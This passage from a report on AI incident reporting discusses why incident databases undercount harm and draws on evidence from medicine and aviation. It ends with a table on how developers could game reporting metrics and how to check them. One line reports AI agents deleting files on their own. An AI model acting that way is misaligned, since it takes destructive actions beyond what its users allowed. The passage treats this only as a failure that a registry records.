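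Incident databases also miss whole kinds of harm. An incident enters a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognizes that AI caused it, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report and accepts it. If half of the incidents passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would get in. Slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event to report, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) notes in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Large companies in English-speaking countries get too much attention, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), non-fatal technical failures tend to get too little attention, and a report can take months to appear.

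These databases can therefore show that a harm exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. A developer can search them for failures missing from its risk register, much as the Edinburgh researchers compared vendors' policies with recorded incidents. It can also use them to find gaps in its tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so a developer that relied on it alone would not test for the 92 failures in the registry that no attacker caused, such as an agent deleting files on its own.

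### Evidence from aviation, medicine and software

Other industries have collected reports for decades, and medical researchers have measured how many cases go unreported. They usually find cases independently, as the New York malpractice study did, and then check how many were reported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* collects several such results for drug reactions, and *Incident reporting systems* gives one for hospital incidents in general.

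| Cases | Share reported |
|---|---|
| All drug reactions in the UK, early 1990s | 10% or less |
| 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction in Canada | 4% |
| 81 patients with severe skin reactions at one Australian center | 72% |
| Incidents found in the records of adult hospital patients | 15% |

The Canadian figure is the most worrying because the reaction is dramatic, often fatal, and treated by doctors who know what it is. Severity alone doesn't make people report. With reporting shares ranging from 4% to 72%, no standard multiplier can convert a developer's count into the true total. Each developer has to measure its own reporting share, and remeasure it when its reporting form or users change.

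Chatbot users are probably less likely than doctors to report problems, because they often don't know that an answer was wrong and few have a professional duty to tell anyone. But the developer of a hosted model can search its logs for similar cases within days, which is much faster than reading paper records.

It is harder to show that reporting reduces harm. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* describes the effect of hospital systems on everyday practice as often minor. It cites a study in which only 3% of processed reports came with written advice on how to prevent a recurrence. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which preventable injuries still occurred in 7% of stays, after decades of safety work. The rate might have been higher without reporting, but hospitals plainly collected far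 more reports than they acted on.

Comparing organizations by their number of reports can mislead. Regulators in England have used hospitals' incident reports to assess their safety, a practice tested in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015). A hospital with many reports may be dangerous, or it may have staff who trust the system enough to use it. A regulator that punishes high numbers will lead hospitals to report less. The same would happen if a government ranked AI developers by how many near misses they report.

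Aviation is the usual model for near-miss reporting. Pilots and others can send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) calls the system mature compared with the less standardized practices for AI in healthcare and content moderation. Yet, as Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA warns that the reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common. The reports are valuable because they describe how a failure unfolded. Flying has become much safer over the decades the system has operated, but better aircraft, training and traffic control all contributed, so it is hard to say how much reporting helped.

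In software, the best evidence is still that outside disclosure speeds up patches, which doesn't establish that it reduces break-ins. Counts of security breaches also depend on who has to report, because laws require only some organizations to disclose them.

Reports help only when they lead somebody to change something, which is the lesson that carries over best to AI. AI developers have one advantage here, since changing a hosted model is much easier than changing the habits of hundreds of hospital staff. Until someone compares harm before and after AI developers open reporting channels, the evidence for these channels will be limited to the individual flaws they uncovered.

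### Judging a developer's channels

People assessing a developer can ask for a few figures, but each needs its own check because the developer can easily improve it without making anyone safer.

| Measure | How a developer could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to decision | Close difficult reports quickly, or count an automatic reply as a decision | Ask for the slowest tenth of cases and the share reopened |
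| Time from event to detection | Date the event from the first alert instead of the first action | Compare with the logs |
| Share of incidents first found by outsiders | Make reporting harder, or claim that staff already knew | Ask for a dated internal record of each earlier discovery |
| Repeat rate of repaired flaws | List a returning flaw as a new one | Have an outsider match new entries with old ones |
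| Share of serious reports that led to a new test or safeguard | Add trivial tests | Run the test on the old model and see whether it fails |
| Share of severe alerts that staff resolved or paused in time | Rate fewer alerts as severe | Review a sample of downgraded alerts |

Average response times can hide the cases that matter most. If a developer decides 90 reports in two days each and leaves 10 open for six months, its median time is still two days. Those 10 may well be the most serious, because hard cases take longest.

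The share of incidents first found by outsiders is the most revealing figure in the table, but also the easiest to misread. In the earlier example, outsiders alone found 15 of the 55 known incidents, and they may also have been first to find some of the 10 that appear on both lists, so their share is between 27% and 45%. A high share suggests weak internal monitoring, while a low share could mean either that monitoring is excellent or that outsiders can't find the reporting form. The number of reports per million sessions helps distinguish between these two explanations for a low share.

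The repeat rate depends on what counts as the same flaw. If 3 of 20 repaired flaws come back within six months, the repeat rate is 15%, but a developer that opens a new entry for each of the three can report zero. The register's linking rule settles most disputes by counting a new case as a repeat if the repaired safeguard should have stopped it.

Some of these measures are harder to game together because gaming one can worsen another. A team that closes reports too fast will have more of them reopened, and one that hides its reporting form will get fewer reports per session. A developer should therefore publish the whole set, with definitions, and mark any year when a definition changed.

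The most convincing check is for an outside evaluator to take a random sample of closed reports and judge each one again from the original evidence. If all the decisions in a sample of 60 were sound, the share of wrong decisions among all closed reports is probably below 5%. The evaluator has to choose the sample, because a developer would pick the reports it handled best.
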